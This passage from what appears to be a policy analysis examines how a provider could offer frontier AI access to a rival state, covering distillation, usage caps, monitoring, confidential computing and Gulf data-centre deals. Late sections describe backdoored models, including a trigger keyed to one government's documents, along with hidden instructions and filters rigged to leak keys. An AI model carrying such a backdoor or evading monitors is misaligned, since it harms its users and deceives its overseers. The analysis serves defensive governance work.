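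The recipient loses more when the provider offers an older model. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Fable's score on a coding test rose from 32.4% to 49.1% between the same two versions. Supporters of benefit-sharing suggest that a provider might offer models one to three generations behind its best. Mythos Preview is three versions behind Mythos 5.2 and was about seven months old by mid-November. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, so access to a model three versions old might give the recipient little that it could not download.

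The provider can also choose how much to disclose about the model it serves. If it discloses little, the recipient cannot easily tell whether it is getting the promised version or a weaker one under the same name. The recipient could run its own tests, but a small reduction in quality would be hard to prove.

### Speed, volume and tools

Providers already charge more for speed. At the standard speed, Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens that a customer sends to Mythos 5.2 and $40 for every million that the model writes, and a faster mode costs twice as much. A provider could give a rival state only the slower service, which would be a minor nuisance for a team checking old code but a serious problem for a hospital trying to understand an attack in progress.

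A cap on tokens limits how much work the recipient can do. A bank might have 20 million lines of code, at roughly ten tokens a line. Reading all of it once would take 200 million tokens and cost $1,600. A careful search might read each line 50 times, using 10 billion tokens and costing $80,000, before counting the model's answers. The price is real and the quantities are invented, but the example shows that a provider could set a cap large enough for one bank and far too small for a country's entire software. The cap would not keep the bank to its own code, since the bank could use the same tokens to search someone else's. Caps also slow down copying a model through its answers.

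Tools matter because a model that can run a program, read the result and try again can do far more than one that only writes advice. Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws it reported without human steering. Over an ordinary API, though, the user often supplies the tools. The model replies with a command, and the user's software runs it and returns the output. A provider cannot remove a tool that runs on the recipient's computers. The group behind the late-2025 operation had built its own software around the model.

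To control the tools, the provider has to offer a finished product instead of an API. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how, in August, the company let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. The user receives only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, and the model rejects requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. Customers can't build their own products on the model, which an API would allow.

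### Offering only defence

A product like this is the closest existing template for a defensive offer to a rival. The recipient would submit its own code and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. *Before parity*, the essay that proposed access to Mythos in exchange for Chinese restraint, called for Anthropic's engineers to do the work. Anthropic's current rules allow a similar arrangement, called a managed service, in which an approved firm's staff use the model for a customer. The customer sends no requests and receives only the finished work. A firm from a third country that both governments tolerated could perhaps be the approved firm.

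A defensive offer would give the recipient much less than general use would. The recipient's schools, laboratories and software companies would gain nothing directly. The offer would therefore not ease Chinese officials' resentment at being refused ordinary use. It would address only their other concern, reported in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, that models like Mythos could be used as weapons against China.

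It would also give the recipient some help with attack. To repair a flaw, an engineer first has to find it, by looking for inputs that the programmers did not expect, and confirm that it is real. The most convincing way to confirm it is to write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program misbehave. An attacker does the same work up to this point. The defender then writes a patch and installs it on every machine, while the attacker looks for a machine without it. Mythos Preview, for example, combined several flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Anthropic reported the flaws so that Linux's maintainers could repair them, but an attacker could have used the same discovery to take over unpatched servers.

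A product that returns patches without exploits makes the attacker's job harder, but a patch still shows which lines were wrong, and a skilled engineer can often work backwards from those lines to an exploit.

The risk to the provider from finding a flaw depends on who else runs the software. A flaw in a program that only one Chinese bank uses can't be used against American targets. But the bank also runs Linux and other shared programs, and a flaw in those could let attackers into machines in the United States as well. The provider could refuse to scan shared code, but that would leave out much of what the bank needs to fix. A better option is to scan the shared code and report every flaw to the program's maintainers and the bank at the same time. Someone could still attack before the patch arrived, but the recipient could not build up a private stock of flaws.

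Scanning the bank's own code poses the opposite problem, because the bank would have to send the code to an American company, which would learn of each flaw as soon as the bank did. The National Security Agency breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and parts of it had Mythos 5 until the White House imposed limits in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A Chinese bank would have to trust that nobody gave the agency a list of the unrepaired flaws in its code.

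That list could stay useful to an attacker for a long time. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic says checking, reporting and patching them now takes longer than finding them. If the bank found 1,000 flaws and could repair 100 a month, it would need ten months to repair them all.

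## How a model can be copied through its answers

Even if the provider vetted every user and guarded the weights perfectly, the recipient could train its own model on the answers it received. This technique, called distillation, limits what the provider gains by withholding the weights.

In its original, narrower sense, distillation meant training a "student" model on the probability that a "teacher" model gave to every possible next token, as well as on the token it chose. APIs don't reveal enough for that, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Developers instead collect the teacher's finished answers and train the student to predict them. The student's weights differ from the teacher's but produce some of the same behaviour.

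In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic warns that student models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to retain the original model's safeguards. Someone who collects answers for training wants the useful ones and has little reason to keep the refusals.

Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do the same with its models. A recipient's engineers would therefore see nothing unusual in training on the answers they had paid for.

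### Four uses of a stronger model

Developers first train a model to predict the text in an enormous collection. They then refine it, often by having it imitate good solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and by having it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a stronger model can help with this training.

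Suppose a laboratory wants to use a stronger model to make its own model better at repairing software. It could ask the stronger model to write thousands of faulty programs and their repairs as training examples, called synthetic data. It could also ask for the step-by-step reasoning behind each repair, known as a reasoning trace, so that its own model learns how to reach an answer. It could have the stronger model remove duplicates and mistakes from the laboratory's existing training data. Finally, it could let its own model attempt some repairs, have the stronger model grade them, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

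Grading is most useful when the task is hard. Almost any model can check a simple sum, but CNAS points out that only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after someone converts it to another programming language.

All four uses run the stronger model on the provider's chips. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, which Chinese laboratories are short of.

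### What the American companies have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had high confidence about which company ran each campaign, based on technical records and, in some cases, on what other companies had seen.

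Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of about 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column of the table applies the same assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
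| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, and vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

For comparison, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 reasoning model on about 6.4 billion tokens, assuming about 8,000 tokens for each of the 800,000 examples. The three companies together would have collected at least 23 times as many. But Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to have had more than a negligible effect on its next model.

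Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An access arrangement that included future models would give anyone copying them new answers to train on with every release.

Google and OpenAI also reported copying that month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the full reasoning of Google's Gemini model, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google traced such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world and did not report any by state hackers. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI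 says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*.

The accusations have grown since then. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned of "industrial-scale distillation" by Chinese companies, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. By then Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories. At the end of September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

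Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the state-run Global Times. They quote a Chinese industry expert who attributes the claims to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. The Chinese government called the September allegations "unfounded accusations" and said distillation was common practice.

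The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and nobody has published server logs or training data that would let outsiders check the claims. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found companies and universities using American models to build training data for Alibaba's Qwen and other systems, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The practice is therefore fairly clearly widespread in China, but the figures for the size of each campaign come only from the American companies.

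### Why a usage cap cannot prevent copying

Suppose a recipient government gives 10,000 officials access, and each uses 100,000 tokens a day by sending the model a few long documents and asking questions about them. Together they would use a billion tokens a day. Their total would pass the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set within a week and reach the low end of Lambert's estimate for the three Chinese companies in 150 days.

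Only some of those tokens would be useful for training. Most would come from the officials' own documents, and if answers made up a tenth of the total, collecting 6.4 billion tokens of answers would take 64 days. Many answers would be summaries of memos, which would be of little use for training a student model to solve hard problems. But a usage cap counts tokens whatever they contain. Copying could also account for only a small share of use, since 6.4 billion tokens is less than 2% of what these officials would use in a year.

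The provider could lower the cap, but to keep the yearly total below 6.4 billion tokens it would have to limit each official to about 1,750 tokens a day, or roughly 1,300 words for questions and answers together. That is too little to have one long report summarised. The bank in the earlier example would need 10 billion tokens for a single careful search of its own code.

Charging for the service wouldn't prevent copying either. At $40 per million output tokens, the standard price of Mythos 5.2, answers totalling 6.4 billion tokens would cost $256,000. A collection of 400 billion tokens would cost $16 million, which a government could easily afford. A cap of a billion tokens a day would prevent a state from collecting 400 billion tokens within a year, but it would still allow a smaller and more carefully chosen collection.

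### How much ability the copy gains

CNAS treats distillation as a serious strategic threat but concedes that nobody can measure precisely how much Chinese models gain from it. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the collected answers and once without. Outside analysts don't have the starting model, its training data, or the answers. Even if they did, they would need training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not apply to later methods.

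Comparing finished models doesn't settle how much copying helps. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because science and programming skills are easier to copy, or equally because Chinese companies use their scarce computing power for the skills that customers will pay for.

Smaller experiments give some idea of what is possible. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on examples produced with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

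| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of its teacher, R1, on every test, while the smallest fell far behind on two of them. The method did not need much data. Epoch AI estimates that the training set had about 4 billion tokens, assuming shorter examples than in its earlier estimate. However, DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning, and American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

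The results also depend heavily on the test. To reach the same score without distillation, a developer would need several times as much computing power for GPQA and at least a hundred times as much for MATH. Across a wider range of skills, Epoch AI finds weak evidence that distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs several-fold. It doubts that this saving would make up for the tenfold advantage leading American companies have over some Chinese ones.

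Lambert is more sceptical. In an August post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that collected answers help most when a laboratory enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. The laboratory still needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which its model learns from its own attempts, and producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. Distillation's share of a model's final performance shrinks as this stage's share grows. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best source of answers. Open research projects have struggled to use the strongest models' answers and have often had better results with a smaller model's.

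CNAS argues that successful companies in a highly competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. That is a good reason to think they gain something, but the gain could be small, because a cheap method can be worth using even if it saves only a few months in a few subjects. Even the White House, which has every reason to stress the danger, says copied models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

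A provider should therefore expect access to shorten the recipient's lag in particular fields, such as programming, but not to eliminate it. But once a Chinese company had released a better open-weight model, others could train on that model's answers without using the American service.

### Hiding, detecting and degrading

Many American companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, and try to stop the model from revealing the rest. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newest safeguards cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. Unnamed sources in the same article said Chinese laboratories had responded to the tighter protection by turning to OpenAI's models, which were less protected. If so, the safeguards reduced copying from Anthropic by more than they reduced copying overall.

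Hiding the model's reasoning also hurts honest users, because an official who has to justify a decision may want to see how the model reached its advice. And it offers little protection when a copier uses the model to clean data or grade answers, because the copier needs only a short verdict such as "correct".

A provider can also look for patterns in the requests to its own API, where it can see what each request contains, which account sent it, where the connection comes from and how the account behaves over time. A single request rarely reveals much. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

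Ordinary government work can look like an attempt to copy the model. A tax authority might send the same instruction a million times, each time with a different tax return. The provider could tell from the content that the answers are unlikely to be meant for training a frontier model. It would have more trouble judging requests from a ministry's programmers, who might legitimately ask the model to fix thousands of bugs and explain each fix.

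When copying is spread across several companies, each sees only part of it. CNAS proposes a forum in which they would share warning signs, including hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can tell whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. American companies already share some information, but are unsure how much they may share under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosing customers' data. CNAS wants the government to clarify this. Cloud companies that resell the models also promise privacy, which can prevent the developers from seeing traffic.

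Google says it has defences that can make a student model perform worse, and Anthropic is working on some. These defences would be awkward in an agreement between states because the recipient already can't easily check that it is getting the model it was promised, and it would also know that the provider could degrade the answers.

### Whether a lawful channel would help

If the two governments agreed on a channel, the provider would know who owned each account and where its requests came from. It could also require the recipient to send all its traffic through one service, so that the provider could see the full pattern of requests.

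The effect on deterrence depends on how well the provider can still detect copying. In the earlier illustration of weight theft, a rival had about a 50% chance of losing its access after an attempt (80% of attempts were noticed, 70% of those attributed, and 90% of those punished). If copying happened through known accounts, attribution would be nearly certain, and the chance would rise to about 72% with the other invented numbers unchanged.

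But the provider might notice fewer attempts. Anthropic does not currently sell Claude in China, so it can close an account it traces to a Chinese laboratory without working out what the laboratory wants. On a lawful channel, it would have to pick out the copiers from thousands of permitted users. If it noticed fewer than 56% of attempts, the chance would fall below the original 50%.

The provider also can't see what happens to an answer after delivering it. A ministry that saved its officials' conversations could give them to a laboratory without ever sending a suspicious request. Developers abroad already buy logs of conversations other people have had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Conversations about tax policy would be of limited use for training, but a government software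 team's could be valuable.

A lawful channel might not add much to the copying of models on general sale. But Anthropic says the campaigns it has detected targeted its generally available models, so a channel to Mythos, which is restricted, could give Chinese laboratories their first steady supply of that model's answers. A defensive product that returned only flaws and patches would reveal much less. Ten thousand flaws with their patches, about as many as the first Glasswing partners found, would be about an eightieth of the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set. But each one would demonstrate the skill that the provider most wanted to keep to itself.

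The agreement would also have to define copying. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, which includes getting around the provider's contractual limits. A state using the lawful channel would have authorised access, so training another model on the answers would be a breach only if the terms forbade it.

The two governments are some way from agreeing on such a term. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times. Later that month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Beijing has since promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses the allegations to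 hold back China's AI industry. A provider that suspected copying through an agreed channel might therefore have to either ignore it or end the service over a charge the recipient denied.

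## What the provider can see, and how that could be limited

To catch someone copying a model, the provider has to study records of what its customers ask. If a customer is a rival government, those records are also intelligence. Questions to a model show what a ministry is doing, as its emails would, but also what it doesn't know. A central bank that spent six weeks asking how a 10% devaluation would affect import prices would reveal its plans to the provider long before it announced them.

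### What a government's use reveals

The signals that help a provider detect copying, which CNAS sorts into four kinds, would also reveal a good deal about a government.

| Signal | What the provider sees | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Prompts, uploaded documents and answers | Draft policies, negotiating positions, unrepaired software flaws |
| Identity | Accounts, email addresses and payment details | Which agencies use the model, and who works on what |
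| Network | Internet addresses and routes | Where offices are, and when staff travel |
| Behaviour | Volume, timing and changes of subject | When an agency faces a crisis or starts a new project |

Hiding the text of requests would protect only the information in the first row. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises business customers to ask what happens to metadata (data about a request, such as its time and size) and which countries' authorities can reach the machines.

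The second question matters because a company's own government may order it to hand over what it holds. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even data stored abroad. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chris Farris raised this concern on behalf of European customers, whose governments are American allies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, goes further. It was meant to make American communications companies help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Chinese officials would take this risk seriously, since Washington obtained records from the bank-messaging network SWIFT after 2001. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese provider, because China's intelligence law of 2017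 requires companies to assist the state.

### Keeping less, or using a separate operator

The simplest protection is for the provider to delete each request once the model has answered it. Companies call this zero data retention. It requires little from the recipient, but the recipient cannot confirm that the provider deleted everything.

It also makes misuse harder to detect. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all requests to its most capable models for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records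 each time they do. Anthropic keeps text longer than 30 days only if its systems have flagged it or the law requires it.

Another protection is to have a separate company run the model and keep users' requests from the developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this for several developers, including Anthropic, through its Bedrock service. CNAS quotes AWS's guarantee that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers", and says this makes copying harder to catch. AWS can see everything a Bedrock customer sends, but Anthropic may see little or nothing. AWS also has less reason to look for copying, because its business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. It sells the open-weight models of the Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of copying.

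In June, AWS made an exception to its guarantee. Customers who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff review them. InfoQ quotes a German user who called this "a deal breaker".

AWS has since stopped sharing content with developers. But AWS's *Data retention* says that customers who use Fable 5 or 5.1 must normally let AWS keep requests and answers for up to 30 days, and that AWS's own staff carry out any human review. Bedrock rejects requests to these models from accounts set to zero retention. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a temporary exception, until the end of 2026, for customers eligible for a newer system from Anthropic.

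That would do little for a rival state, because AWS is an American company under the same laws as Anthropic. An operator from a third country would be more independent, but it would need the weights on its machines, and its own government could demand the records.

### Logs that the customer keeps

Anthropic developed the newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after banks and other regulated businesses objected to the June policy. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

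An early version went out to customers in late November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If a scan finds a possible attack, the customer gets an alert with details of the exchange. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data behind it.

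OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company learns only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to show it more. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that outsiders could not check the central claim until OpenAI published its promised technical paper.

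These systems suit a bank because the bank and the developer want to catch the same people, such as a thief with a stolen password or an employee misusing an account. A rival government, however, may itself be the one misusing the service. If a state laboratory used it to plan an attack, the detailed alert would go to that state, while the provider would learn only that something had happened. A government that controlled the storage and the keys could also delete an incriminating log before the next scan. Anthropic's examples of the misuse the system looks for are offensive cyber and biological work and stolen credentials, and they do not include copying.

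The banks also had bargaining power that a rival state might lack. Anthropic announced the new system less than two weeks after OpenAI offered an alternative, and within three months of introducing its June policy. A state could not threaten to switch providers if its agreement covered only one company's models.

### Computing on data the operator cannot read

Ordinary encryption protects a request on its way to the provider and in storage, but the model needs the plain text to compute an answer. Homomorphic encryption would let the model compute directly on encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) concludes that the technique is not yet ready for frontier models.

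The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip processes the data and the machine's operator cannot read it. A request would go through these steps:

1. The provider starts the model inside the protected environment. The hardware blocks the rest of the machine, including its operating system, from reading the environment's memory, and switches off debugging tools.
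2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. This signed proof of which software is running is called remote attestation.
3. The recipient's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version its experts have approved.
4. If the two match, the recipient's computer encrypts the request so that only the protected environment can open it.
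5. The environment decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back. If the approved software keeps no logs, nothing readable remains.

This need not slow the service much. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4% to 8% fewer tokens. On the newer B200, Confidential.ai's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. A service that needed 1,000 chips without protection would need about 1,031 after a 3% loss and about 1,667 after a 40% loss. The B200 tests used a single server. Encrypting the traffic between chips is one of the main causes of the slowdown, so a model spread over many servers could slow down more.

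*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple already processes some requests from its users' devices this way, and that Meta does so for WhatsApp. Frontier developers are at an earlier stage. In late November OpenAI invited a few business customers to test Private Inference, which would hide requests from the company even during processing. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, price or launch date.

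Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. An approved program could still save a copy of every request, so someone has to read its code. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's version, Private AI Compute, because Google has not released the code or the finished program for outsiders to inspect. A frontier developer would be at least as reluctant to show a rival state the software that runs its best model.

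The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the main makers of these chips, are all American. Anyone who obtained a signing key could forge a proof and trick the recipient into sending its secrets to an unprotected machine. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel hardware with an attack called TEE.fail, using a device costing less than $1,000 placed on the connection between a processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the provider has. Moving the machines to the recipient's territory would give the recipient that access instead, which it could use to try to steal the weights.

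Even if the hardware protections worked, the provider would still see the information in the other three rows of the table. The recipient could hide much of it by sending every agency's requests through one government gateway at a constant rate, adding dummy requests when real use is low. If real use filled a third of that capacity, the government would pay for three times what it needed. The provider would also lose most of the account and timing patterns it uses to detect attempts to copy the model.

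### Reporting only violations

The provider wants to find misuse and copying, which may require comparing the content of thousands of requests. The recipient wants nobody outside its government to read any of them. A possible compromise is to put the provider's filters inside the protected environment, where they can scan everything but report only violations. Shevlane gives the example of a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks as well as privacy. Tetali works at OpenAI, which is building such checks.

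False alarms are a serious problem for this design. Suppose 10,000 officials each send 50 requests a day, five of the 500,000 requests break the rules, and the filter catches all five. If the filter also wrongly flags one permitted request in a thousand, it will produce about 505 alerts a day, of which about 1% are real. A provider that could read the requests could dismiss most of the false alarms, but one that sees only the category and severity of each alert has to either believe the recipient's explanations or punish the recipient for things its officials did not do.

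Alerts can also leak secrets. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, each alert can take 64 forms and so carry six bits of information. A rigged filter could use 43 alerts to send a 256-bit encryption key, which would take about two hours at 505 alerts a day. The provider could then read any recorded traffic that the key protected. Limiting the filter to one yes or no a day would make the leak take more than eight months, but would give the provider very little to act on.

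The recipient would therefore want to inspect the filter before approving it. The provider would want to keep the filter secret, because a copier who had it could test prompts privately until they passed. A neutral laboratory could inspect it for both sides, but would have to repeat the inspection for every update. When someone finds a way around a safeguard, the provider will want to install a repair within hours, but a careful inspection could take weeks. The agreement would have to specify whether the service stops during the inspection or keeps running with the known weakness.

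A monitoring team staffed by both states could screen out the false alarms. The system would encrypt each flagged exchange so that opening it required a key from each state. One analyst from each state would read it in a secure room and report only whether it broke the rules. If each case took five minutes, 505 alerts would take about 42 hours, or about one working day for six pairs of analysts.

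The recipient would have to accept that a foreign analyst can remember what they read and might work for an intelligence service. The provider would have to rely on the filter to select the right exchanges, and on the recipient to turn its key even when the content embarrasses it. The agreement could count repeated refusals as a breach. Even so, a joint monitor seems realistic only for work that is not very sensitive. Schools and hospitals could perhaps accept one, but a defence ministry almost certainly could not.

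### A different model for one customer

A provider could also use its control of the service to change the answers. It could serve a weaker model or make the answers less useful for copying the model. It might also add hidden instructions to a ministry's requests, or retrain a version of the model to leave subtle flaws in the ministry's software.

One way for the recipient to check whether it is getting an altered model is to put the same questions to the official service and to an ordinary account in a third country. A model's answers vary, so a small difference takes many questions to detect. Suppose the normal version solves 75% of a set of programming problems and the altered one 65%. By the usual statistical standards, the recipient would need about 330 problems on each account to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the altered version solved 73%, it would need about 7,500.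 A provider that recognised the test could also serve the normal version until the test was over.

Attestation offers a better check, because the fingerprint can cover the weights and any hidden instructions as well as the software. If the provider listed each version's fingerprint in a public register, the recipient could confirm that it was getting the same model as other customers. Apple keeps such a register for its private cloud, and its devices send data only to servers whose software is listed there. An AI provider that did the same would have to give up secretly tailoring the model to the recipient, including any secret defences against copying.

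A matching fingerprint would not rule out a trap in the version that everyone uses. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when its instructions said the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when they said it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A provider could in principle choose a trigger that appears only in Chinese government documents, so a Swiss bank testing the same model would find nothing wrong. The recipient's best defence would be to have its own engineers or an open-weight model review the answers, though this is more likely to expose a flaw in a program than a slant in policy advice.

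## Gulf data centres as a template for access on the recipient's soil

As long as the machines are in the provider's country, the recipient has to send every request abroad and has no physical control over the service. The provider could instead put the machines in the recipient's country and keep control through contracts, export licences and its own staff. American companies are building data centres of this kind in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Washington has approved chips for a similar scheme in Saudi Arabia. Both countries are American partners, so neither case shows how well the arrangement would work with a hostile host, but they do show the conditions Washington sets for exporting its best AI chips in large numbers.

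### From a minority stake to a campus

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which binds them but not the US or UAE governments, though both governments advised on it. Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers.

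Microsoft can fine G42 for breaking the deal and enforce the fine through arbitration in London, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Microsoft could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the UAE's courts.

Members of Congress worried that China would get American technology through G42. A House committee had found "extensive ties" between the company and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that G42 denied any connection to China's government or military and said it had avoided Chinese companies since 2022. G42 also promised to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and it sold its Chinese investments. But a fund overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, took over those investments, according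 to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which cites Bloomberg.

The US government approved the first chip licence under the partnership in September 2024, for a site that Microsoft would run itself. Axios reported, citing people familiar with the licence, that Microsoft had to keep out anyone working for the Chinese government or an organisation headquartered in China, and that the same rule applied to other countries under a US arms embargo. The site also could not train models for people from any of these countries.

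The US and UAE governments reached their own agreement in May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. They announced a data-centre campus, the largest outside the United States, that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centres. A week later OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt part of the campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In return, the UAE would invest in OpenAI's American data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE*.

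### Chips in instalments

The Commerce Department released chips for the Gulf in stages, first to an American operator and later to the hosts' own companies.

| Date | Who could receive chips | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Chips equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | The equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of newer GB300s |
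| November 2025 | G42, and Humain in Saudi Arabia | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies and eight American companies | AI chips without a licence |
| July 2026 | G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | The same, but only until 6 April 2027 |

The November allocations provided more computing power than Microsoft's, because one GB300 is as powerful as several A100s. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a Microsoft executive called his company's licence a "first step" that might lead to one for G42. G42's approval came nine days later. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the two November approvals as a regulatory precedent.

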